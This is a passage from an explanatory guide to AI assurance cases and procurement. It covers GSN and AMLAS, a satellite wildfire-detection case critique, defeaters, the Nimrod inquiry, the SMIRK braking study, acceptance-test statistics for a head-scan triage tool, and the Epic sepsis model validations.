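At every split, they have to explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above. Suppose the van's developer argues that the detector rarely misses a sign, the guard catches most misses and the brakes work. All three can be true and the van can still fail too often if the conditions that make the detector miss a sign also stop the guard from catching the miss. The argument therefore needs another sub-claim about common causes of failure.

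### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to draw an assurance case as a tree. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the authors split the claim, and a circle at the bottom refers to a piece of evidence, called a solution. Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished, so a buyer with little time can find gaps quickly by looking for diamonds first.

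*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the claims-argument-evidence form, which has the same basic parts but emphasizes the reasoning more.

Neither form guarantees good reasoning. Many strategies in AMLAS begin with "Argument over", as in "Argument over the specified ML safety requirements". This wording describes how the claim is divided but gives no reason to think the list of requirements is complete.

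### What ready-made patterns save and risk

A pattern is a partly written argument with placeholders for the details of a particular system. AMLAS has six, one for each of its stages. Paterson and colleagues explain that reusing an argument saves work and spreads good practice, but can be dangerous when the argument doesn't suit the new system.

Authors can also copy an assumption from a pattern without checking it. The first AMLAS pattern, for example, includes the assumption that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues describe how this assumption failed for an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage: the system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue. The team had to reconsider its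 original hazard analysis.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers patterns for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. The developer uses one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. The paper encourages analysts to look for gaps in the patterns, but its step-by-step procedure ends by finding a "suitable solution" in the system's documents for every lowest-level claim. The procedure has no step for seeking contrary evidence or for leaving a claim unsupported, so an author who follows it mechanically will produce an argument tree that looks complete.

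### A wildfire case in full

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned system of eight small satellites. A neural network on each satellite looks for fires in images of the ground and sends a short text alert with their location. An alert is only 5 kilobytes, compared with about 20 megabytes for a full image, so alerts can reach the ground before the full images.

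The system has two hazards: emergency services may miss a real fire, or they may respond to a false one and be unavailable elsewhere. The researchers based the performance limits on FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service. In condensed form, their case looks like this:

| Part | Content | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The network meets its share of the system's safety requirements | The sub-claims below |
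| Context | Oregon, by day, excluding desert, sea and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| Assumption | Engineers have identified the right requirements for the whole system | A separate case for the whole system |
| Argument | Finding and locating fires controls the first hazard, and limiting false alerts controls the second | Written reasons for each requirement |
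| Sub-claim: location | Every reported point is less than six pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire | Internal tests, though one independent test image failed |
| Sub-claim: detection | The network finds 95% of real fires | Eight misses in 1,000 small test images, and at most seven in simulated satellite passes |
| Sub-claim: false alerts | The network reports fire in no more than 52 fire-free images a month | No false detections in the 1,000 test images, but up to 96 in the simulated passes |
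| Sub-claim: conditions | All these limits hold for every listed land type, fire size, cloud level, time and season | Independent test images, of which every urban one failed |

The researchers add supporting arguments that the data, training and testing were good enough for people to rely on these results. One is that a team from another organisation collected the independent test images.

The evidence that the network detects fires is fairly strong. In the simulated passes over Oregon, it made 921 detections and missed at most seven fires, or 0.76%, well below the permitted 5%.

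### The sub-claim that the evidence does not reach

The evidence about false alerts is much weaker. The researchers had no reliable record of which fires were burning when the satellite took the images, so they inspected the images by eye. Because some cases were ambiguous, they counted the errors under three different rules.

| Rule for ambiguous cases | Missed fires | False detections | False share of detections |
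|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.85% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 9.44% |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network met the limit of 52 under the first two rules and "marginally missed" it under the third. But the count under the third rule, 96, is almost double the limit. More importantly, the limit is for a month, and the counts come from a set of simulated passes. If those passes represented one day of operation, even the count under the moderate rule would amount to about 810 false detections a month. The limit also applies to images, whereas the researchers counted separate detections.

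The limit is also too loose. FIRMS raises about 52 false alerts a month across the United States, out of about 5,000 detections. Oregon has less than 3% of the country's land, so its share would be one or two a month if false alerts were spread evenly. A fairer comparison is the share of detections that are false, which is about 1% for FIRMS and nearly three times that for the network under the moderate rule.

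The test on 1,000 images produced no false detections, but it doesn't rule them out in full satellite images. Each test image was a tile of 48 by 48 pixels, and a full satellite image contains about 1,435 such tiles. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a false detection rate of up to 0.3% per tile, or an average of about four per full image.

In GSN, this sub-claim should have the diamond that marks unfinished work. To finish it, the developer could run the network for at least a month, check its alerts against reports from the ground, and compare the total with a limit calculated for Oregon.

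### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of GSN that lets reviewers draw defeaters into the tree. A rebutting defeater, such as the failed urban images, is a counter-argument to a claim. An undercutting defeater, such as the mismatch between simulated passes and months, weakens the support for a claim without showing the claim to be false.

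Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0. They want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have looked hard enough to be confident that no new information would overturn it. They also want each step to rest on an established theory, such as the statistics of independent tests, and people to argue against the case as well as for it.

The authors can respond to a defeater by finding evidence that answers it, changing the system or narrowing the claim. If none of these is possible, they can record it as a residual doubt and ask the owner to accept it knowingly. For the wildfire system, part of the record might be:

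| Defeater | Response |
|---|---|
| Every urban test image failed | Remove urban areas from the claim |
| Nobody has counted false alerts over a month | Leave the sub-claim open until a trial provides the count |
| The network isn't meant to work at night, but the whole system must report a fire within three hours of its start | Add another source of alerts at night |
| The network put one fire in the wrong place, and nobody knows why | Keep investigating, and record a residual doubt |

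Hawkins and colleagues recommend documenting the urban limitation, and they are still investigating the misplaced fire. The night-time problem is easier to overlook because it falls between two assurance cases. Hawkins and colleagues left the three-hour requirement out of the network's case because they reasoned that it depends mainly on how often satellites pass and how fast messages travel. Each part of the system could therefore meet its own requirements even if a fire that started at 9 pm went unreported until morning.

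### Putting a number on confidence

An owner may reasonably ask how confident the case should make them. Some confidence figures come directly from data, such as the 95% upper bound on a miss rate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) goes further by breaking a whole system's safety target into numerical requirements for its components. These numbers describe how the system behaves. Confidence in the argument itself, including its assumptions and the steps between claims, is harder to quantify, although *Safe AI* (2022) describes methods for doing so.

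The simplest method is to estimate the probability that each sub-claim is true and multiply them. With ten sub-claims at 95% each, and a top claim that needs all ten:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This assumes that the doubts are independent. The probability that all ten sub-claims are true would be only 50% if no two could be false together, and 95% if a single shared cause would make all ten false together. The ten judgements are therefore consistent with any figure from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related, which the people writing the case rarely know. A Bayesian network can represent these relationships, but somebody has to estimate them.

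Another approach, Dempster-Shafer theory, keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. An assessor might assign 70% to the claim, 10% to its opposite and 20% to neither. This makes missing evidence more visible, though the percentages are still judgements. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, avoid probabilities and count how many of the identified defeaters a team has eliminated. But a team that has eliminated seven out of ten can raise its score to 17 out of 20 by adding ten trivial defeaters and dismissing them.

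Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and showed that they can produce implausible results. They found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice, and advised against basing release decisions on them without further validation.

None of these methods can account for a hazard missing from the case. It can also be unclear whether "confidence" refers to the case or to the system. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring AI ethics, quotes a definition of confidence as certainty that the case is well structured and correct, which is different from the probability that the system will stay within its limit.

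For the van, the developer should report statistical bounds wherever the data support them, and list the remaining doubts in words. The owner learns more from "We have not tested the detector in snow" than from a drop in overall confidence from 92% to 88%.

### The Nimrod inquiry

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

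He called the actual case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer.

Large cases make such failures easier to miss. *LLMs as Judges* cites an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may check the presentation instead of the argument itself.

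### Confirming what the authors believe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to asking people to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and that people trying to show it is unsafe will find different evidence. She therefore prefers to start from hazard analysis. She also points out that advocates of safety cases have offered opinions and instructions but little data on whether the cases work.

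Haddon-Cave's remedy was to keep the document but rename it a "risk case" and make it shorter and easier to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger and respond by searching for defeaters. Defenders can also point out that a good case already includes hazard analysis, and that writing the argument down lets outsiders challenge it. Outsiders can see the problem with the wildfire limit only because Hawkins and colleagues published their reasoning.

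These replies show that a good case is possible, but Leveson's objection is about what people tend to do. A developer with a launch date has little reason to look for a defeater that would delay the launch, even if the method requires it. Owners can change that incentive by paying a separate team to attack the case and judging the team by the flaws it finds.

### Whether cases improve decisions

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a study for NASA. They grouped their findings under seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, with the evidence for and against each. A survey like this can explain why practitioners value assurance cases, but it can't measure how often the cases improve decisions.

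The evidence for AMLAS is similarly limited. Hawkins and colleagues mention more than 1,000 downloads of its guidance, which shows interest. Paterson and colleagues say published studies provide some evidence that people can apply the method in several sectors. They are still evaluating whether it produces clear safety cases. A team can complete every stage without making a better decision than it would have from ordinary test reports.

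Researchers could directly test whether an assurance case helps reviewers find flaws. They could plant the same flaws in two sets of documents, one arranged as an assurance case and the other as ordinary reports, and give each set to a different group of reviewers. If the group with the assurance case found more of the flaws in the same time, owners would have a good reason to pay for one.

### An independent case for emergency braking

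*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports what its authors believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not create it. Over two years, the team built SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian braking system. The system is very simple, but its assurance case is large, with all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS requires. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data plan.

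The team tested the detector on 208,884 new images. The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the team added a guard that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The guard cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided all but two collisions. In both collisions, the pedestrian started within 20 metres of the car.

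Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but their own figures contain a defeater. The limit on repeated misses of the same pedestrian allows 1% of five-frame sequences to fail, and 2.3% failed with the guard in place. The results table lists this as a pass because it gives the limit as 3%.

The slices also show that about 2,600 of the 2,972 misses within 80 metres were of men, although Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group, mainly because the detector misses them at long range. Without the guard, the system missed men and women at almost equal rates, but with it the system missed 3.8% of men and only 0.13% of women. The guard may have been rejecting a particular male figure that was missing from its training data. On a real car, that would be a serious hazard, and it needs an explanation even though the overall miss rate is within its limit.

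The simulator also limits the case, because its scenes contain only what the team puts in them. The tests therefore give little evidence about whether the car would brake for a mailbox or a deer. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this, and they published the software, data and argument, so others can find flaws in the case.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Researchers have used language models to draft assurance cases and suggest defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* tests them as reviewers. It turns established review criteria into formal rules and uses these to write instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and the paper scores their reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

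DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models wrote fairly good reviews, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help. The researchers conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. All four models are well behind those available in late 2026, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer, and newer models may make fewer errors.

A buyer choosing a model now should find out what share of real flaws it catches. The buyer could give it published assurance cases with known flaws, such as SMIRK's change from 1% to 3%, and count how many of the flaws it finds.

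Using language models to look for weak points in an assurance case is safer than using them to write it. If a model invents a defeater (a reason to doubt the argument), an engineer wastes an hour checking it, but if it invents a plausible reason why a test covers snow, the reviewers may stop looking for problems. Models also make it easy to produce hundreds of well-written pages, which would worsen the problem of excessive paperwork.

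### The release decision

The developer reviews its own case first. In regulated industries, an authority then decides whether to accept it. *LLMs as Judges* says the usual standard is that the case has no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. The owner still decides whether to use the system.

Each signature should cover something its signer can know. The developer's chief engineer can sign that the evidence is complete, including the failures, and the assessor can sign that the argument supports the claim. A named executive at the organization that owns the system, with the power to refuse, should sign for the remaining doubts. People may resist signing. Borg and colleagues found companies highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even for a system that runs only in a simulator, and the team had to obscure which partner had contributed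 what.

The approval should name the version, the place, the period and the conditions. As the wildfire case stands, a fire service could justify only a limited trial alongside its existing sources of alerts. Its approval might read:

> We approve version 1.0 for a three-month daytime trial in Oregon, outside urban areas. Dispatchers must confirm each alert with another source before sending a crew, and must keep using their existing alerts. The developer must count false alerts each month and investigate every missed fire.

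The fire service should also decide in advance what would end the trial. It might withdraw approval if the network exceeds the monthly limit on false alerts, dispatchers start ignoring its alerts, or the developer changes the software without a new review. The service should name the person who can switch the alerts off and make sure they can do so without the developer's agreement.

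## What a commissioning owner should ask for and check

An owner who buys a finished product rarely gets an assurance case as complete as the wildfire one. More often, the supplier provides a brochure, a summary of test results and perhaps a certificate. Although the owner could not have built the system, they know better than the supplier how a mistake would affect the people who depend on it. They also know better what happened in their own past cases, which they can use to test the system.

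In an invented example, a hospital wants a tool that checks head scans as they arrive and moves those with signs of bleeding to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient whose bleed the tool misses waits longer but does not go home untreated. The hospital therefore accepts a higher miss rate than the 2% it allows for a tool that decides who sees a specialist. It requires this tool to detect at least 90% of real bleeds. The share of real cases detected is called recall, or sensitivity in medicine.

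### Writing down the need and the unacceptable outcomes

The hospital's managers should write down what they need before they see a demonstration, because afterwards they are likely to describe the product they saw. For example, they could write "A radiologist reads every scan with bleeding within 30 minutes of its arrival." Asking for "an AI triage solution" instead would specify a purchase and rule out alternatives such as an extra radiologist in the evenings.

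They should then list the outcomes they cannot accept. If false alarms fill the front of the queue, a patient with a bleed may wait longer than they would now, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, such as flagging no more than 10% of the scans without bleeding. Radiologists may read unflagged scans less carefully, which no limit on the tool can prevent, so the hospital has to plan training and spot checks. The tool may also stop working overnight while staff keep waiting for flags.

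The description should cover the scanner models, the patients' ages, the hours of use and the staff who will see the flags. Suppliers cannot guess these details, and a claim made without them may not apply to the hospital.

### Rights to evidence in the contract

Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign. The hospital should ask for these rights in the contract:

- a copy of the supplier's assurance case, including failed tests and open doubts
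- a test on the hospital's own scans before full payment, with freedom to share the results with other hospitals
- the exact version number, and notice before any change to it
- logs that the hospital can export, including after the contract ends
- prompt warning of serious failures at other customers
- access for an assessor whom the hospital chooses
- a way out, without penalty, if the tool misses its agreed limits

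If a supplier objects that some of this is a trade secret, it can show the material to an assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses that too, the hospital should treat any claim that depends on the material as unsupported. A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to grant some of these rights, so the hospital should check before signing the contract.

The hospital also has duties, such as maintaining the scanners and training the staff. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a UK advisory body, recommended in September 2026 that contracts set out the risk controls and commitments of both parties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from carrying the whole burden once a product is in use. *MHRA Sets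 Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the commission also wants a way to identify which version of a device is in use. A hospital can write the shared commitments and version identification into its next contract without waiting for new rules.

A contract matters more where the law is unclear about who pays for harm. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors. She welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law.

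### Ten questions about the supplier's case

A manager can ask these questions without knowing how a neural network works. The supplier should answer in writing.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do you claim, for which version and in what conditions? | "Release 3.1 flags at least 90% of bleeds in adults, on these four scanner models." | "It's 95% accurate." |
| Where does it not work? | "Children, patients with recent brain surgery, and blurred scans." | "We haven't found any limits." |
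| What happens to a patient when it misses a bleed? | A list of hazards, with the expected delay for each | "A doctor always checks." |
| Whose data did you test it on? | "Scans from three hospitals that supplied no training data." | "A random fifth of our images." |
| How did you decide the right answer for each scan? | "Two radiologists read it separately, and a third settled disagreements." | "We used the billing codes." |
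| How does it perform on our equipment and our patients? | Counts and intervals for each scanner and patient group | One overall average |
| What went wrong in testing? | A list of failures, with the fixes and those still open | "Nothing significant." |
| What happens if it stops? | "After five minutes without a result, scans return to the normal queue and an alarm sounds." | "We guarantee 99.9% uptime." |
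| May we speak to a customer who stopped using it? | A name and a telephone number | A testimonial |
| Who will tell us about changes and faults, and how quickly? | A named person, within two working days | "We publish release notes." |

Several of the poor answers may be true. A doctor may well check every scan, but this doesn't establish how long the patient waits or how carefully the doctor looks at scans the tool ranked last.

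The hospital should also pick two or three figures from the case and ask for the list of test scans behind each one. A supplier that needs weeks to find these lists probably doesn't keep good records. Comparing the requirements with the results table takes no engineering knowledge either, and can reveal a changed limit like SMIRK's.

### What certificates show

Suppliers often answer safety questions with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. An auditor reads records and interviews staff, but certification does not require anyone to run the head scan tool.

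The certificate is still useful, because a certified supplier is more likely to know which data trained which version and to have someone responsible for complaints. The hospital should check the certificate's scope, because it may cover a different product or office. It should also check the expiry date and whether a national accreditation body has approved the certifier.

Regulatory approval of a medical device covers the product only for a stated use, and sometimes involves no outside check. HTN reports the commission's finding that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest risk class, so regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The hospital should ask which class the tool is in and who assigned it.

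### Hiring an independent assessor

A hospital without the skills to judge the case can pay for third-party assurance, in which people outside the teams that develop and use the system examine it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from accountancy, where an audit checks a company's statements, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. The paper also describes assurance as continuing throughout the system's life and aiming to improve the system.

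An assessor can judge only what the supplier lets them see. An assessor who gets only a slide deck and an hour with the sales team cannot reach a useful verdict, so the assessor's report should list what they asked for and did not get. The assessor must also understand both machine learning and the setting where the system will be used, because someone who has assessed credit scoring may not think to ask whether a radiologist confirmed the bleeds.

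If the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor is less independent because its next job may depend on a favourable report. It is better for the hospital to pay, perhaps sharing the cost with other hospitals considering the same tool. But the hospital may also want a particular answer, especially if its chief executive has already announced the purchase. The assessor should therefore report to somebody other than the manager who proposed the purchase.

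*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommends the arrangements that older professions have: a framework of skills, regular tests of competence, public registers of members, and published disciplinary decisions. It also recommends requiring professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. Until these are common, buyers have to vet assessors themselves. They can ask for an earlier report with the client's name removed, and ask how often the assessor has advised against a system.

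The UK government wants to build this market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Third-party firms were a fairly small part of the total. A buyer can't judge the quality of the industry's work from these figures.

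Progress since then has been modest where buyers most need it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, mention an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. They suggest that the government's AI Security Institute help set requirements for assurance firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service then certify firms that meet them. In November 2026 the plan was still a proposal, and the government that published the roadmap had left office.

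### A prototype assurance process

Kim and colleagues have designed a process that an outside assessor could follow. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring. The assessor then interviews everyone involved, including users and the people the system affects, using a set of questions for each role. The assessor uses a second matrix to rate the work and its results against good practice, and a template to turn the findings into a report with recommendations.

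The researchers applied the process to a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the process is usable and uncovers problems specific to each system, but that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who designed the process also carried out both trials, so the results don't show whether other assessors would reach the same conclusions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested whether better processes cause better outcomes. A useful next trial would have two separate teams assess the same system, then compare their reports with the failures that occur over the following year.

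### What regulators already require

The law may already have required the supplier to produce some of the evidence, and asking for a copy takes little effort. Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a standard under which every piece of critical software traces back to a requirement. Carmakers have ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI. The EU's AI Act has a "high-risk" category that includes many systems used in hiring and some that are safety components of other products.

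| Sector | Main evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Hazard analysis of the whole aircraft, traceable software, and a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours | DO-178C dates from 2011. The EU's aviation regulator proposed detailed guidance on AI in November 2025. |
| Road vehicles | Hazard analysis, tests of the system and its components, and a safety argument | The three standards date from 2018, 2022 and 2024. Britain plans to have its law on automated vehicles fully in force in 2027. |
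| Medical devices | Clinical evidence for the stated use, risk management, and follow-up after sale | Britain tightened its rules on follow-up in June 2025. Draft guidance on changes to AI devices is due by the end of December 2026. |
| EU high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, technical documents, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | The rules apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. |

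The EU postponed its dates from August 2026 and August 2027, so an owner should confirm the current dates before relying on them. For most of the listed uses, suppliers will check their own compliance, so the CE mark on such a product will not mean that an outsider has tested it. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

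Britain is revising its approach to medical AI. An independent commission published a report on 10 September 2026 with 44 recommendations, drawing on evidence from more than 12,000 people. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, summarises them. The commission wants the regulator to monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on one approval. It also wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety record, and the regulator to have stronger enforcement powers, which HTN says would include fines. New models would be authorised in stages and would first work under close supervision.

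Staged authorisation suits systems whose performance becomes clear only in use, but it moves part of the testing into hospitals. A hospital that takes a tool at the first stage needs staff to count its failures. The commission therefore also recommends a readiness toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they can run such a product safely. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do this.

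Hospitals buying AI now are still working under the existing rules, although the government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on 6 October. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that a full timetable will follow by spring 2027, and that the regulator will consult during 2027 on how to classify AI devices.

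### An acceptance test with 200 known cases

Even if a regulator has approved a tool, the hospital still has to find out how it performs on its own scanners and patients. For example, if the supplier of a tool that detects bleeding claims a sensitivity of 95%, the hospital can run it on 200 past scans with confirmed bleeding. If the tool flags 184 of them, its sensitivity on those scans is 92%.

Another 200 scans would have given a slightly different figure, so the hospital needs the range of true sensitivities that fit the result. The textbook formula for a 95% interval is:

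0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200) = 88.2% to 95.8%

This is a little too favourable when the rate is close to 100%. A more accurate formula, the Wilson interval, gives about 87% to 95%.

The result does not show that the tool meets the 90% minimum, because part of the interval is below it. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would flag at least 184 of 200 bleeds about one time in five, and even a tool at 88% would do so about one time in 20. The supplier's claim of 95% is also in some doubt, because a tool with that sensitivity would miss 16 or more bleeds only about 4% of the time. The hospital should therefore ask why its result is lower.

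To check that a tool meets the minimum, the hospital can decide in advance how many scans to test and how many misses to allow, so that a tool at exactly 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing. A larger test gives a tool that is better than 90% a higher chance of passing.

| Scans with bleeding | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true 95% | Chance of passing at a true 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
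| 200 | 12 | 80% | 18% |
| 650 | 52 | Over 99% | 54% |
| 1,350 | 116 | Over 99% | 80% |

With 16 misses, the tool would have failed the smallest of these tests. If its true sensitivity is 92%, it meets the hospital's minimum, but a test with 200 scans showing bleeding would still reject it more than four times out of five. The hospital needs about 650 such scans to give the tool an even chance of passing, and about 1,350 to give it a good chance. If the hospital scans 10,000 heads a year and one in 20 shows bleeding, it would need about 16 months of records to find 650 cases.

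A hospital testing a tool that detects bleeds on scans shouldn't extend the test after a disappointing result. It should start again with new scans and include every confirmed bleed from a continuous period, because doctors who pick cases from memory will probably pick large, obvious bleeds. The set must include bleeds that the radiologist missed and somebody found later, or the test will measure only whether the tool agrees with the radiologist.

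### Reading the misses and the false alarms

Suppose 40 of the 200 scans came from the hospital's oldest scanner, and the tool missed the bleed in eight of them. That would mean it detected 80% of the bleeds on that scanner and 95% on the others. The supplier's claim may be correct for newer machines, and the hospital could use the tool only on those. Because the staff noticed this pattern after seeing the results, they should check it on new scans before limiting the tool to newer machines.

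The test also needs scans without bleeding, to measure false alarms, and the two kinds should appear in realistic proportions. Suppose the supplier tested 500 scans with bleeding and 500 without. The tool flagged 475 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the supplier reports that 90% of the tool's flags are correct. At the hospital, only 50 in every 1,000 scans show bleeding. The tool would correctly flag 47 or 48 of these and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only a third of its flags would be correct, even though its error rates are the same as in the supplier's test.

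The supplier should not keep the hospital's test scans, because the hospital may need them to test the next version.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model without good evidence that it worked on their patients. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of likely cases. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test of the model at a hospital that had no part in building it. They checked the model's scores for adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019 against records of which patients developed sepsis.

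Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports poor results. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of those cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. At these rates, 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model would catch 23. It would raise 180 alerts, about 157 of them false.

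The researchers also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning the model had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported a substantially better AUC, so a large data set did not ensure that the model would work in Michigan.

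Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same patients but described them as only 7% of those with sepsis.

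The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so an alert that follows is of little use.

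Other hospitals could not rely on Michigan's result alone. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could have found a published study to support either buying or rejecting the model.

### What followed

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the supplier's figures were reasonably accurate.

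The sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients with sepsis. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not develop sepsis.

The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model helps none of them, it catches about 42% of Michigan's cases, although doctors may recognise many of the excluded patients without help.

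The alerts were already live during the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem with a silent test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. For almost six months, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. The hospitals ran this test before considering whether to use the model.

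Dutta and colleagues then compared the same scores with three common definitions of sepsis. The number of cases among the 198,494 encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A supplier could improve its figures by choosing a convenient definition, so a contract that promises a certain sensitivity must state what counts as a case. The timing of the scores also mattered. A doctor's order for a lactate test is an early sign that they suspect sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before that order, the AUC under one definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is closer to the performance a hospital would be paying for.

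Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. A hospital that wants to know has to compare patients' outcomes with and without them.

### Making the decision and naming who watches

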